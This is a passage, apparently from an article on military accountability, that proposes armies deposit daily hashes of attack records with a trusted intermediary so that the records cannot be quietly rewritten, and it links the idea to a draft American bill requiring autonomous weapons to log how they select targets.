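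An army could adopt part of the scheme without a treaty or new device. Altmann suggests that a trusted intermediary could hold the hashes and later confirm that a recording is authentic. If an army deposited a hash of its attack records every evening, it could no longer rewrite them unnoticed after an accusation, although it could still omit an attack or record it falsely before the deposit. The draft American defence bill would require autonomous weapons to record how they select targets. Adding a daily deposit would cost little and give outsiders a reason to believe those records.
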